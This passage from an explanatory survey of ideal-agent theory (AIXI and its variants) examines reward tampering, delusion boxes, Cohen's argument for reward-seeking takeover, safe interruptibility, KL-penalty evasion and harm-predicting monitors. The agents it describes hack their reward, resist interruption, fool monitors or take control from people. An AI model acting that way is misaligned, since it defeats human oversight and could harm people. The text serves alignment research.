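The market must also use more computing time than the traders. Otherwise, a trader could calculate today's price for the statement "today's price for this statement is below 0.5" in time to bet on it. The trader would buy if the price was below 0.5 and sell if not, gaining at least 0.5 on each bet. A computer a thousand times faster does not change which traders the criterion covers, because the criterion does not depend on constant factors in computing time. It therefore cannot measure the benefit of buying that computer.

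Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer's theory of bounded inductive rationality applies a similar idea to decisions. Each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward, and the agent makes its own estimate of the reward it will get. In the long run, the agent's estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent estimates, the agent can dismiss it only if the total shortfall between promised and actual rewards in tests keeps growing.

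An agent of this kind learns to solve a repeated version of the five-and-ten problem. Suppose the \$5 bill gives a reward of 0.5 and the \$10 bill a reward of 1. One hypothesis always recommends taking the \$10 and predicts a reward of 1. As long as the agent's own estimate of its reward is below 1, it has to keep testing this hypothesis, and every test yields the predicted reward. The estimate must therefore rise to 1. Since estimates cannot exceed rewards on average, the agent must take the \$10 almost every time.

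Such an agent needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it tests, but its guarantee is also a long-run average. It could choose badly in its first million decisions and still satisfy the definition. It also has to be able to repeat its tests, which may be impossible after a rewrite that destroys its ability to keep records or restore its old program.

### Whether an AIXI approximation would want more computing power

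AIXI has no use for more computing power, but a program that approximates it might benefit from more. Nobody has established whether such a program would recognize the benefit. AIXI's formula assumes that the agent will take the best action at every future step, so an approximation that keeps this assumption may expect to choose equally well with or without an upgrade. An approximation that instead predicts its own later behavior could learn from past upgrades that higher rewards follow them.

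The effects of upgrades are harder to predict than the effects of damage. A program can often simulate a weaker version of itself, but it may need a much stronger version's computing power to calculate what that version would do. So it would have to extrapolate from past upgrades, and a series of upgrades might take it far beyond anything it had observed. Wyeth also leaves open whether off-policy AIXI would seek computing power because it mistakes its earlier errors for interference.

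## What the theory still says about reward, human oversight and caution

Alignment researchers still use the theory of ideal agents to warn that some kinds of agent would behave badly and to guarantee that some designs would behave well. A warning matters if it describes even one plausible way for a real system to fail, but a guarantee applies only if all its assumptions hold. Guarantees therefore weaken much more than warnings when an agent is part of its world, faces opponents or changes its computing power.

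### An agent that can alter its own percepts

Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau introduced the *delusion box* in 2011, which stands between an agent and the rest of its world. At every step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program for the box. The box runs this program on the percept from the world, and the agent receives only the output. A program that copies its input leaves the percept unchanged, while one that always outputs reward 1 gives the agent the highest possible reward, whatever happens in the world.

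Suppose useful work earns an agent 0.7 per step. The agent thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the box works, and expects no reward from it otherwise. Using the box is worth 0.8, so the agent tries it. Once the box has worked, its value rises to 1. Ring and Orseau argue that some other goals lead to the same behavior:

| Agent | What it maximizes | Does it deceive itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximizing | The reward in its percepts | Yes, by setting the reward to 1 |
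| Goal-seeking | Percepts that show a goal reached | Yes, by displaying success |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of the next percept | Yes, by making all percepts alike |
| Knowledge-seeking | Information about the world | No, because its own program's output teaches it nothing |

In *AIXIJS*, Aslanides (2016) ran a similar test with a simplified Bayesian agent in a maze. One tile dispensed rewards, and another modified the agent so that every later percept carried the maximum reward. The agent searched for the dispenser until the other tile came within its planning horizon of six steps, then went straight to that tile, after which it had no reason to do anything useful.

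Knowledge-seeking agents can have a different weakness. Aslanides found that two versions, which value improbable percepts, stopped exploring when they found a source of random noise, because noise remains surprising. A third version, which values percepts by how much they change its beliefs, explored normally because it learned nothing from the noise.

The delusion box violates none of AIXI's assumptions, because a program can simulate the box and the world behind it as a single computable environment. A reward-maximizing agent that knows about the box uses it because that is optimal. Removing the Cartesian boundary only adds other ways to manipulate the reward, such as editing the memory that stores it. Limited computing power may keep an agent from discovering any of these methods, so the warning about reward manipulation applies more to strong agents than to weak ones.

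### How an agent might come to control its reward

A real agent has to work out what its reward depends on. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that no observation can refute the hypothesis that what matters is the reward signal itself. In their example, a magic box measures how good the world is and displays a number from 0 to 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen: the reward equals the number on the box, or it equals the number the camera sees. The agent can test them by holding a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward then matches the number on the paper, which refutes the hypothesis about the box.

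In an interview for a podcast, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the six premises that lead from this example to a catastrophe:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it tests hypotheses when the information is worth the cost.
3. Its prior does not overwhelmingly favor the hypothesis about the box.
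4. A test costs little compared with the reward the agent can still earn.
5. The agent's actions are varied enough for some plan to give it lasting control over its reward.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can defeat the people who try to stop it.

An agent that only taped the paper to the camera would soon lose its reward, because people would notice and shut it down. To keep the reward at its maximum for as long as possible, it would have to prevent anyone from interfering. Cohen expects it to then guard against ever smaller risks, such as a comet strike. Raising the chance of permanent maximum reward from $1-10^{-6}$ to $1-10^{-7}$ still increases expected reward, so the agent has a use for any energy it can get, including the energy people need to grow food.

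Some agents do not satisfy the premises. Premise 3 probably fails for a chess program, because the hypothesis that winning produces reward is far simpler than one about a computer on Earth that reports who won. Premise 4 fails for an agent that maximizes only its next few rewards, because a test would use up much of that short period.

Designers might try to teach the agent the difference by covering the camera themselves and pressing a button that marks the resulting reward as invalid. But the hypothesis about the camera then needs only the addition "unless someone has pressed the button". Cohen thinks it may be worth studying whether many such additions could make this hypothesis too complex for the agent to consider. He is more pessimistic about using other AI systems as guards. If they would also take control of their rewards given the chance, a more capable agent could offer them all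 maximum reward forever in exchange for not interfering.

Alex Turner disputes the claim that trained agents pursue reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, he defines a reward optimizer as an agent that would reliably choose getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. Training uses reward to change an agent, which may end up caring about something else. Similarly, a monk may predict that a drug would feel better than meditation and still refuse it because he does not want it to change his goals. Turner limits his claim to training methods that adjust a policy directly, without planning in a model of the world. The forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer gwern disagrees and considers reward the target of many kinds of learning algorithms.

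Cohen replies with the example of an agent that has to play one unfamiliar video game after another. It can succeed only by treating the score as evidence about what it should do, whatever its deeper reason for wanting a high score. Critics answer that a player who dislikes cheating would behave the same way until cheating became possible. This is a good objection to inferring an agent's goal from its success in training, but it does not apply to AIXI, which maximizes reward by definition.

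The argument remains a serious warning even if its premises are uncertain. If each of the six premises independently had a 90 percent chance of being true, the chance that all six were true would be about 53 percent. A safety guarantee that depended on six such assumptions would fail to apply almost half the time. The argument already includes opponents and a physical reward channel. Making the agent weaker or its human opponents stronger could undermine premises 5 and 6, but only while that balance of power lasted.

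### Goals other than reward

An agent could also raise its reward by rewriting the program that calculates it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compares this to an experiment in which researchers placed electrodes in the pleasure centers of rats' brains. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter propose an agent that judges all future events by its current reward function. Like the realistic agents that preserve their goals, it has no reason to make the program always return 1.

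This does not remove the incentive to cover the camera. If the current function scores the number in the camera's image, the agent can get full marks by covering the camera with a sheet of paper that has a 1 written on it. The designer also has to choose a function that the agent cannot satisfy by altering its percepts.

Wyeth and Hutter extend AIXI to a much wider choice of goals. Their version has a utility function that scores entire histories of actions and percepts, and the percepts need not include a reward. They point out that AIXI might seek power at people's expense however they administered its reward, so designers may prefer a goal they can specify separately and replace.

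An optimal policy provably exists for every continuous utility function. Continuity means that a long enough beginning of the history determines the utility to any desired precision. Discounted reward meets this condition because distant rewards hardly matter. Without continuity, there may be no best policy. Suppose an agent gets utility $1-1/n$ if it first presses a button at step $n$, and 0 if it never does. Pressing one step later always gives more utility, but waiting forever gives 0.

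The theorem shows that these goals make mathematical sense, but it does not identify a safe one. Such a utility function still depends only on the agent's actions and percepts. If it rewards percepts of healthy patients, the agent can get them from a delusion box even if the patients are sick. Knowledge-seeking agents also fit into the framework and have no reason to use the box, but their goal of learning about the world does not include avoiding harm to people.

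If we interpret missing probability as the chance that the agent dies, we must assign a utility to every history after which it might die. Interpreting it as ignorance requires utilities only for infinite histories, and Wyeth and Hutter find that the resulting values are somewhat easier to compute.

### Interruptions that leave no lesson

People who supervise a learning agent may have to stop it before it does something harmful. Each interruption changes the agent's experience, so it may learn to avoid situations in which people interrupt it. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Stuart Armstrong define an agent that does not learn this.

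In their model, an interruption temporarily replaces the agent's policy with another one chosen by its supervisors. Let $h_t$ be the history at step $t$ of an agent that people sometimes interrupt, and let $\pi$ be the policy it would follow if the interruptions stopped. In the strong version of the definition, the agent is *safely interruptible* if

$$V_\mu^*(h_t)-V_\mu^\pi(h_t)\to 0$$

where $V_\mu^*$ is the value of the best policy from that point on. Both values assume that no more interruptions follow. The agent thus learns to do its original task as well as possible, as if nobody were ever going to interrupt it. Supervisors must be able to raise the probability that an interruption succeeds toward 1, though slowly enough for the agent to keep exploring.

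Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a warehouse robot. Suppose it can earn 0.6 by sorting boxes indoors, or go outside, where it earns 1 for carrying in a box. On half of its trips, rain starts, and a person makes it turn back with no reward. Whether the robot learns to stay indoors depends on its learning algorithm:

| Algorithm | Value of going out | Value of staying in | Learned choice |
|---|---|---|---|
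| Sarsa | $0.5\times1+0.5\times0=0.5$ | 0.6 | Stay in |
| Q-learning | 1 | 0.6 | Go out |

Sarsa, a standard learning algorithm, estimates the value of a move by adding its reward to the value of the robot's next move, even if a person forced that next move. Q-learning uses the value of the best next move instead. Interruptions change which moves the robot makes, but carrying in a box is still the best move when the robot is outside.

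Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible in environments with finitely many states, given enough exploration. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if it uses the next action the agent would have chosen without the interruption. They also modify Lattimore and Hutter's exploring version of AIXI to be safely interruptible in every deterministic computable environment, though in a weaker sense that averages over time.

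This guarantee depends heavily on the boundary between agent and environment, because the interruption changes the agent's action without being an event in its environment. But a robot that sees someone walk toward a switch and then receives no reward can learn about the switch as it would about any other obstacle. The definition also does not cover how the agent's actions affect whether people can interrupt it.

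The repair that helps AIXI with the anvil problem makes this difficulty worse. Off-policy AIXI compares its intended actions with the results, so it can learn that a magnet disturbs its arm. It also learns this way that half of its trips outside fail, so it values them at 0.5 and stays in. Ordinary AIXI treats the forced return as its own choice and still values carrying in a box at 1. A designer who wants an agent to avoid damage without avoiding its supervisors therefore has to make it treat interference by supervisors differently from interference by things like the magnet.

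*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) places safe interruptibility in a family of methods that make an agent indifferent to some feature of its environment, such as whether people turn it off. These methods change the reward in simple ways that people can apply even if the full reward is too complex for them to understand. If an agent expects a total reward of 10 if it continues and 4 if people stop it, for example, an extra reward of 6 for being stopped makes the two outcomes equal.

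In principle, this indifference holds however capable the agent is, but only if the extra reward is the right size. A reward of 7 would give the agent a reason to get itself stopped, and 5 would give it a reason to resist. A perfectly indifferent agent still has no reason to repair a broken off switch or to install one in its successor.

### An agent that plans for the worst plausible world

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), Cohen and Hutter describe an agent that avoids dangers its designers have not thought of. The agent collects its most probable hypotheses, in order, until their total probability exceeds a threshold $\beta$. It then judges each policy by its lowest value under any of these hypotheses. If a human mentor seems likely to do better than the best policy's lowest value, the agent lets the mentor act.

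As with Mentee, the agent's performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and the probability that it defers goes to zero. The new guarantee covers *unprecedented events*, which have never happened in the agent's history. For any such event and any small $\delta$, a high enough $\beta$ ensures with probability at least $1-\delta$ that the agent never causes the event before the mentor does. Designers do not have to define the event, but a more complex event requires a higher $\beta$.

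The proof relies on hypotheses similar to the punishing environment behind the dogmatic prior. Every hypothesis about the world has a variant that makes the same predictions until the event happens and predicts reward 0 forever after. If describing the event takes 10 extra bits, the variant starts with about 1/1,024 of the original's weight. Experience cannot change this ratio until the event happens. With only these two hypotheses, any $\beta$ above 1,024/1,025, or about 0.999, puts the variant in the set. The agent then expects no reward after the event and prefers to let the mentor act.

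The dogma that stopped AIXI from finding out about a harmless button protects an agent here from unknown disasters. The drawback is the same in both cases, since a sufficiently pessimistic agent also avoids unprecedented beneficial events. It makes a discovery only by means that resemble what it has already seen, or if the mentor goes first.

This guarantee requires that the true environment be in the hypothesis class and that the agent calculate the worst case correctly. The theorem covers only events that the agent causes through its actions, so it does not cover a fire that starts in the agent's overheated computer. An opponent could also trick the mentor into causing the event once, after which it would no longer be unprecedented. In the podcast interview, Cohen says he has been trying to build a pessimistic learner and has had trouble making its model of the world run efficiently.

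### Staying close to an imitator

Developers of language models often use another form of caution. They first train a model to imitate human text, then train it to earn reward while penalizing it for departing too far from the imitator. The usual measure of this departure is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is how much evidence, on average, the agent's actions give an observer that the agent is acting and not the imitator. If the agent always takes an action to which the imitator gives a probability of 1/1,024, the divergence is 10 bits.

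Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, prove that this penalty may restrain an agent very little if the imitator is an ideal Bayesian predictor. Let $U$ be the agent's utility function, $\xi$ the imitator, $h$ the history so far and $E$ a previously unprecedented event that has just happened. For any value $v$ below the best one possible, there is a policy $\pi$ whose value is higher than $v$ and whose divergence from the imitator, over the whole remaining lifetime, is at most

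$$K(U)+K(E)+K(v\,\xi(h))+d$$

bits. As before, $K$ is the length of the shortest program. The third term is the length of a description of one number that the search for a good policy needs, and $d$ is a small constant for the code that does the searching. The proof has four steps:

1. Take any hypothesis about how the human demonstrators behave.
2. Construct a variant that behaves identically until $E$ happens and then follows the high-reward policy. This takes a certain number of extra bits, say 30.
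3. Before $E$, both make the same predictions, so no amount of human data can reduce the variant's share relative to the original.
4. After $E$, the imitator therefore gives at least about a billionth of its probability to the high-reward policy. An agent that follows that policy pays at most 30 bits, once.

Averaged over a million actions, this comes to 0.00003 bits per action. The event can be as simple as the agent's clock reaching a certain date. The human demonstrators may never have done anything like what the agent does next, but the imitator has no data on how they act in the new situation, so it cannot rule that behavior out. More data helps extremely slowly, because the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter new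 road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The direction of the KL divergence adds another problem. Suppose a trusted person never takes some dangerous action, while the imitator and the agent each take it once in a thousand steps. The imitator closely matches the person by the measure used in its training, and the agent matches the imitator exactly, but the agent's divergence from the person is infinite.

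Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with the language model Mixtral. Their agent played a teacher in a written conversation, while Mixtral, without further training, played the student and served as the imitator. Each time the student replied, another model scored how positive the reply sounded, and this score was the agent's reward. An episode lasted 256 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The agent could diverge from Mixtral by a total of 10 or 20 nats, about 14 or 29 bits.

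The agents learned to make the teacher say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5, and silence left room for many more replies. The agents used much of their budget at the start. Once the conversation was silent, Mixtral predicted further silence, so staying silent used little more of the budget. With the larger budget, the agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies.

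A budget of 10 nats allows behavior that the imitator produces about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. When they had GPT-3.5 compare the teachers, it chose the original Mixtral over the 10-nat agent in 84.7 percent of comparisons and over the 20-nat agent in 88.7 percent. In longer conversations with the same total budget, and so less divergence allowed per token, empty replies were about as frequent for the 10-nat agent and more frequent for the 20-nat agent, which makes a low average divergence per token a poor sign of safety.

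The experiment supports the claim that an agent can, with little penalty, redirect an imitator to simple behavior that people rarely show. It does not test whether a policy is simple because it maximizes reward, an assumption behind the theorem's most serious conclusion. Mixtral is also far from an ideal Bayesian predictor. These gaps would invalidate a guarantee, but the warning still holds if better predictors might also tend not to rule out simple behavior.

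Imitation without further reward training may be safer. Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that even advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction, and they rebut six opposing arguments. The KL penalty theorem is compatible with this view, because an imitator rarely produces the strange behavior unless an agent has a reason to select it.

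Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the imitator with a pessimistic one. It keeps all sufficiently plausible hypotheses about the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose one hypothesis gives actions A and B probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The imitator then takes A with probability 0.7, takes B with probability 0.1, and asks for help with the remaining probability of 0.2.

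If the true hypothesis about the demonstrator is in the set of plausible hypotheses, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. An agent that stays within a given KL divergence of the imitator then stays at least as close to the demonstrator, and it never does anything the demonstrator would never do. If the plausibility threshold is below $\delta$ times the true hypothesis's prior weight, that hypothesis always stays in the set with probability at least $1-\delta$. For a prior weight of one in a million and $\delta=0.01$, the threshold has to be below one in a hundred million, so the set may contain many hypotheses that disagree.

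The imitator asks for help less and less often, in the sense that the cubes of its probabilities of asking have a finite sum. This condition still allows many requests, since a probability of $1/\sqrt{t}$ at step $t$ meets it and leads to about 2,000 requests in the first million steps. Nobody yet knows how to approximate the pessimistic imitator efficiently, and the guarantee would be lost if its group of models missed one important hypothesis. Cohen and colleagues also accept that staying close to human behavior could limit how far the agent's abilities exceed ours.

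### Estimating harm before an action

A separate predictor could also check an agent's proposed actions and block the dangerous ones. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) consider a predictor that has several hypotheses and doesn't know which one is right. If the predictor averages their estimates of harm, the wrong hypotheses can outweigh the one that correctly predicts harm. Relying on the most pessimistic hypothesis is safe but may block every action, so the predictor also has to consider how plausible each hypothesis is.

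For each theory, their method multiplies its current probability by the probability of harm that it predicts. It then uses the prediction of the theory with the highest product:

| Theory | Current probability | Predicted chance of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| B | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.040 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.018 |

The average prediction of harm is about 0.07, but the cautious estimate, which comes from theory B, is 0.50. Suppose the observations are independent draws from the same source and the true theory has a nonzero prior. Then, with probability 1, the true theory's current probability eventually becomes the highest and stays highest. From then on, the cautious estimate is at least as high as the true theory's prediction of harm. If the true theory's prediction were higher, the product of its current probability and its prediction would be the highest,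 so the cautious estimate would have come from the true theory.

The estimate in the table is safe if A is true, though much too high. It is too low if C is true, so the guarantee does not yet apply. The theorem states that the required time will come, but it gives no way to recognize when it has.

An acting agent's observations usually depend on one another, and the true theory may then never become the most probable. Bengio and colleagues also study this case, but their bounds for it hold only with a chosen probability and become looser as that probability rises. One such bound uses the same fact as the pessimistic imitator, that with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true theory's current probability never falls below $\delta$ times its prior $w$. Whenever this holds, the true chance of harm is at most the highest product divided by $\delta w$. With $\delta=0.1$ and $w=0.5$, the table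 gives a limit of 0.8. With $w=0.05$, the limit is 8, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1.

Once the true theory is the most probable, the first guarantee covers every proposed action, even one an opponent chose to deceive the predictor. A practical predictor can only approximate these probabilities, and an agent that searches through millions of actions may find one that the approximation wrongly rates as safe. Giving the agent more computing power makes this search easier unless the predictor also improves.

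The agent may also be able to tamper with the evidence of harm. Bengio and colleagues consider cases where an agent reaches a state in which harm has occurred but the record shows none. As with the number on the magic box, a theory about real harm and a theory about recorded harm can fit all past data equally well. The cautious method can help because it gives extra weight to the theory that predicts real harm, provided that the predictor includes this theory and assigns it a high enough probability.

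## Whether trained AI systems resemble the ideal agents

The guarantees for cautious agents assume a predictor that weighs all its hypotheses exactly. In practice, developers train neural networks on large amounts of data. Theorems about AIXI or an ideal imitator apply to these networks only to the extent that training produces something similar.

### How prediction training leads toward a Bayesian mixture

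Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a text. If the model gives probability $p$ to the token that comes next, its loss is $\log(1/p)$. A network that minimizes this loss behaves like a Bayesian even though nobody programs it to do so.

Suppose each training sequence comes from one of two coins, chosen at random. The first lands heads 90 percent of the time and the second 10 percent. Of the sequences that begin with heads, 82 percent have heads again on the second flip, so the network with the lowest average loss predicts a second head with probability 0.82. A Bayesian who began with even odds between the coins would calculate the same number, $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1$.

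*Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) replaces the coins with programs. If a universal computer runs random bits as its program, a particular program of $K$ bits comes up with probability $2^{-K}$, and the computer's outputs follow the universal prior. A network trained on enough of these outputs would converge to Solomonoff induction if it could represent that predictor and training could find it. Grau-Moya and colleagues call both assumptions unrealistic.

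They also prove that the programs need not come from fair coin tosses. Under mild conditions, any computable distribution that gives every program some probability produces the universal prior of some reference computer. Sampling can therefore favor programs with interesting outputs, and when they did this, the yield of such programs rose by a factor of 137. But the theorem does not guarantee that the resulting reference computer is a good one, and a bad one can stop AIXI from ever trying a useful action.

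Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) extend the argument to language models in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*. They argue that a model trained to predict huge and varied datasets learns to compress them and to approximate Bayesian inference. This argument also supports the use of AIXI in *From AGI to ASI* as the endpoint of AI progress. Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest that a language model's ability to pick up a new task from a few examples may be a sign of rough Solomonoff induction.

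### Networks trained on random programs

In 2024, Grau-Moya and colleagues trained five kinds of network, each in three sizes, on sequences of up to 256 symbols. One source of data had a known best predictor, a Bayesian mixture called context tree weighting. The largest transformer and the largest LSTM both matched it. Transformers are the type of network behind most language models, and LSTMs are an older design that reads one symbol at a time and updates a running memory. On sequences four times as long, the LSTMs still did well but the transformers failed.

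To produce the universal data, the researchers generated random programs in a language with seven instructions and ran each for up to 1,000 steps. Nobody can compute Solomonoff induction for comparison, so they used the lengths of the programs to calculate a loose upper limit on its loss. Every network had a lower loss than this limit without seeing the programs, and larger networks generally did better than smaller ones. Transformers trained only on this data also became slightly more accurate on fifteen algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings.

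The match with context tree weighting is good evidence that ordinary training can produce a Bayesian mixture over a limited class. The results on random programs are weaker evidence, because a network can beat a loose limit and still be far from Solomonoff induction. The networks were also small by current standards, so we can infer little about today's models from their failure on longer sequences.

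Later work has extended this approach and questioned what it shows. Bloem's *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) gives another theoretical justification for training on randomly generated data. In *Compression via Pre-Trained Transformers* (2025), Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues found that small transformers could learn several kinds of data from raw bytes but usually did poorly on kinds they had not seen. They contrast this poor performance with that of large foundation models.

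*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) objects that good prediction is compatible with Solomonoff induction but is not evidence of it in particular. Conventional compression programs also favor simple data. LZW, for example, builds a dictionary of repeated strings without looking for a program that generates the data. A short program can generate the digits of $\pi$, but they contain no obvious repetition for LZW to use.

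No trained network can be fully universal, because every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, traces this argument to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Legg also uses it. Trained networks can therefore only partially resemble the ideal agents, and the dispute is about how far the resemblance extends.

### Self-AIXI

Even an excellent predictor does not by itself choose actions to reach a goal. To choose actions, AIXI adds to prediction a search through all possible futures, which no trained system performs. In *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023) replace most of that search with more prediction.

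Their agent, Self-AIXI, has the usual mixture of environments, $\xi$, and a second mixture, $\zeta$, of policies. It uses $\zeta$ to predict its own actions from those it has already taken. After history $h$, it chooses

$$\pi_S(h)=\arg\max_a Q_\xi^\zeta(h,a)$$

where $Q_\xi^\zeta(h,a)$ is the discounted reward it expects if it takes action $a$ now and then behaves as $\zeta$ predicts. By the agent's own estimate, the chosen action is at least as good as its predicted behavior. The action then becomes new data for $\zeta$, so later predictions include the improvement. Catt and colleagues think this design could make good use of language models, because a better predictor leaves less work for planning. In their experiments, a simplified Self-AIXI beat a simplified AIXI in three environments and equaled it in two.

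Improving one step at a time can leave the agent stuck. Suppose button A always pays 0.5. Button C pays nothing at first, but two presses in a row unlock a reward of 1 at every later step. With a discount factor of 0.9, an AIXI that knows this values the two presses at $0.9^2=0.81$ and makes them. A Self-AIXI that has always pressed A has to predict what it would do after pressing C once. If it expects to press C again with probability $p$, and otherwise to return to A for good, the first press is worth

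$$0.9\,\bigl(0.9p+0.5(1-p)\bigr)=0.45+0.36p$$

This exceeds 0.5 only if $p$ is above about 0.14. If the agent's prior over policies makes $p$ smaller, it keeps pressing A and never observes what it would do after a first press of C.

Catt and colleagues exclude such cases with an assumption they call "sensible off-policy". It compares the agent's average shortfall from the best value after the worst next action with its shortfall after the action it takes, and limits how much larger the first can be. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first must be less than about 11 percent larger than the second. Catt and colleagues only conjectured that Self-AIXI satisfies this condition in all but exotic cases. Meulemans and colleagues proved with a counterexample that Self-AIXI can fail to converge to AIXI.

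Kim and Lee repair the theorem by making Self-AIXI act at random with a small fixed probability. In the example, the agent eventually presses C by accident. Pressing C again is then worth 0.9 and pressing A only 0.5, so the agent completes the sequence.

### An agent without a model of its environment

Self-AIXI still needs a model of its environment. Kim and Lee's agent, AIQI, predicts only how much reward it will collect over the next $H$ steps after each possible action. It takes the action with the highest predicted reward, apart from occasional random choices. The actual reward total is known only after $H$ steps, so AIQI rotates among at least $H$ predictors, which ensures that each predictor's last target is known by the time its turn comes again.

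With a discount factor of 0.9, Kim and Lee's proof guarantees that AIQI eventually stays within 0.1 of the best value if it looks 66 steps ahead, rounds the totals to thousandths, rotates among 104 predictors and acts at random once in a thousand steps. The theorems for the three agents have different assumptions:

| Agent | Main assumptions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Self-AIXI | The classes contain the true environment and the agent's own policy; sensible off-policy | Expected value in the mixture approaches AIXI's |
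| Self-AIXI with random actions | The classes contain the true environment and the agent's own policy | Eventually within a chosen margin of the best value |
| AIQI | Each predictor's class contains the true probabilities of the rewards that AIQI's own policy earns | Eventually within a chosen margin of the best value |

All three agents need a grain of truth about themselves, which reflective oracles can supply but real computers cannot. The two agents that keep acting at random will also eventually take any action that leads to a trap.

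AIQI has another weakness, which matters for systems trained on other people's behavior. Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 if the agent completes a difficult sequence of moves, 0 if it starts the sequence but makes a mistake, and 0.2 if it chooses an easy alternative. AIQI observes a player who completes the sequence one time in ten. It learns that starting the sequence is worth 0.1, so it chooses the alternative, even though it could have made every move correctly. AIXI would use the same data to learn how the task works and then plan the whole sequence. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI can fail in this way no matter how much of the other player's behavior it observes.

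In tests on three small games, a simplified AIQI earned more reward than a simplified AIXI with the same computing time, though the AIXI version can play optimally given far more time. Together with the theorems, this result undermines the objection that trained systems cannot resemble AIXI because they do not search through all futures, but it does not show that trained systems do resemble AIXI. Catt and colleagues point out that Self-AIXI's guarantees no longer hold if a black-box predictor replaces the Bayesian one, and a neural network is a black box in this sense.

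### Why a good average can hide bad failures

Trained networks only approximate the predictor with the lowest loss. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, calculate what a small gap can cost. Let $\eta$ be the network's excess loss in bits, added up over a whole sequence and averaged over the training distribution, and let $w$ be the prior weight of a particular environment. The network's total squared prediction error in that environment is at most a constant times

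$$\log\frac1w+\frac{\eta}{w}$$

The first term also applies to the ideal predictor. The second comes from the approximation and can be very large in rare environments, but the extra error is at most about $0.69\eta$ when averaged over all environments by their prior weights.

The proof that the second term is unavoidable uses a network that fails only after an improbable opening. Suppose the ideal predictor gives an opening string a probability of one in a million. The network makes ideal predictions everywhere else, but after this opening it gives each of the two possible symbols probability one half for the next 10,000 steps. This adds at most 0.01 bits to its average loss, so a test on typical sequences would hardly detect the problem. But in an environment that always begins with this string, the network guesses for all 10,000 steps, even if the pattern is simple.

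Li and Teng suggest this helps explain why language models do well on benchmarks but can do badly on rare tasks. The theorem establishes that such failures are possible, not that any actual model has them. It also implies that developers can remedy them by devoting a share $\lambda$ of the training data to a neglected family of tasks. The limit on the extra error for that family then depends on $\eta/\lambda$, however rare the family was before. At a share of 5 percent, this term is $20\eta$. A network's ability can therefore depend on what its developers chose to train it on, whereas Solomonoff induction's error limit for a task depends on the length of the task's program.

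An agent makes the problem worse, because searching for actions with high predicted reward can lead it to the rare situations where the prediction is wrong.

### Reward in training and competence across goals

Another objection is that a trained system may not share AIXI's goal of maximizing reward, or may have no single goal, if Turner is right that training with reward need not produce an agent that pursues reward. A network that learned many separate habits could get as much reward in training as one that plans how to get reward, and the two might behave very differently in a new situation.

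*General Agents Contain World Models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that one can extract a model of the environment from the choices of an agent that is good enough at many goals. The proof does not assume that the agent is optimal, has a prior or receives a reward, so a system this competent contains such a model even if it does not maximize reward.

Their method gives the agent a choice between two goals. Suppose button B gives a reward with an unknown probability, and the agent will press it 100 times. Before it starts, the agent must choose whether to aim for at most $k$ rewards or more than $k$. If B gives a reward 70 percent of the time, a perfect agent switches from the second goal to the first when $k$ reaches 70. An experimenter can therefore estimate the probability by varying $k$ and observing the agent's choices.

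An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, but only by a limited amount. Suppose the agent can handle goals made up of as many as $n$ steps, and its chance of reaching each goal is at least $1-\delta$ times the highest possible. If an event has true probability $p$, the error in the extracted probability is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

With $p=0.7$ and $n=101$, an agent that falls short by up to 10 percent reveals the probability to within about 0.07, and one that succeeds only half as often as possible still reveals it to within about 0.09.

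The world-model theorem does not contradict Kim and Lee's result, because it applies to agents that are competent across many goals, and AIQI pursues a single reward. The theorem also does not apply to agents that pursue only immediate results. It assumes an environment with finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and no traps, so the agent can get from any state to any other. If a system's abilities are uneven, the extracted model may be poor where the system is incompetent. The theorem thus supports part of the resemblance, since a broadly capable agent must have information about how its world works, but it does not show what the agent will use that information for.

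### Models that acted outside a simulation

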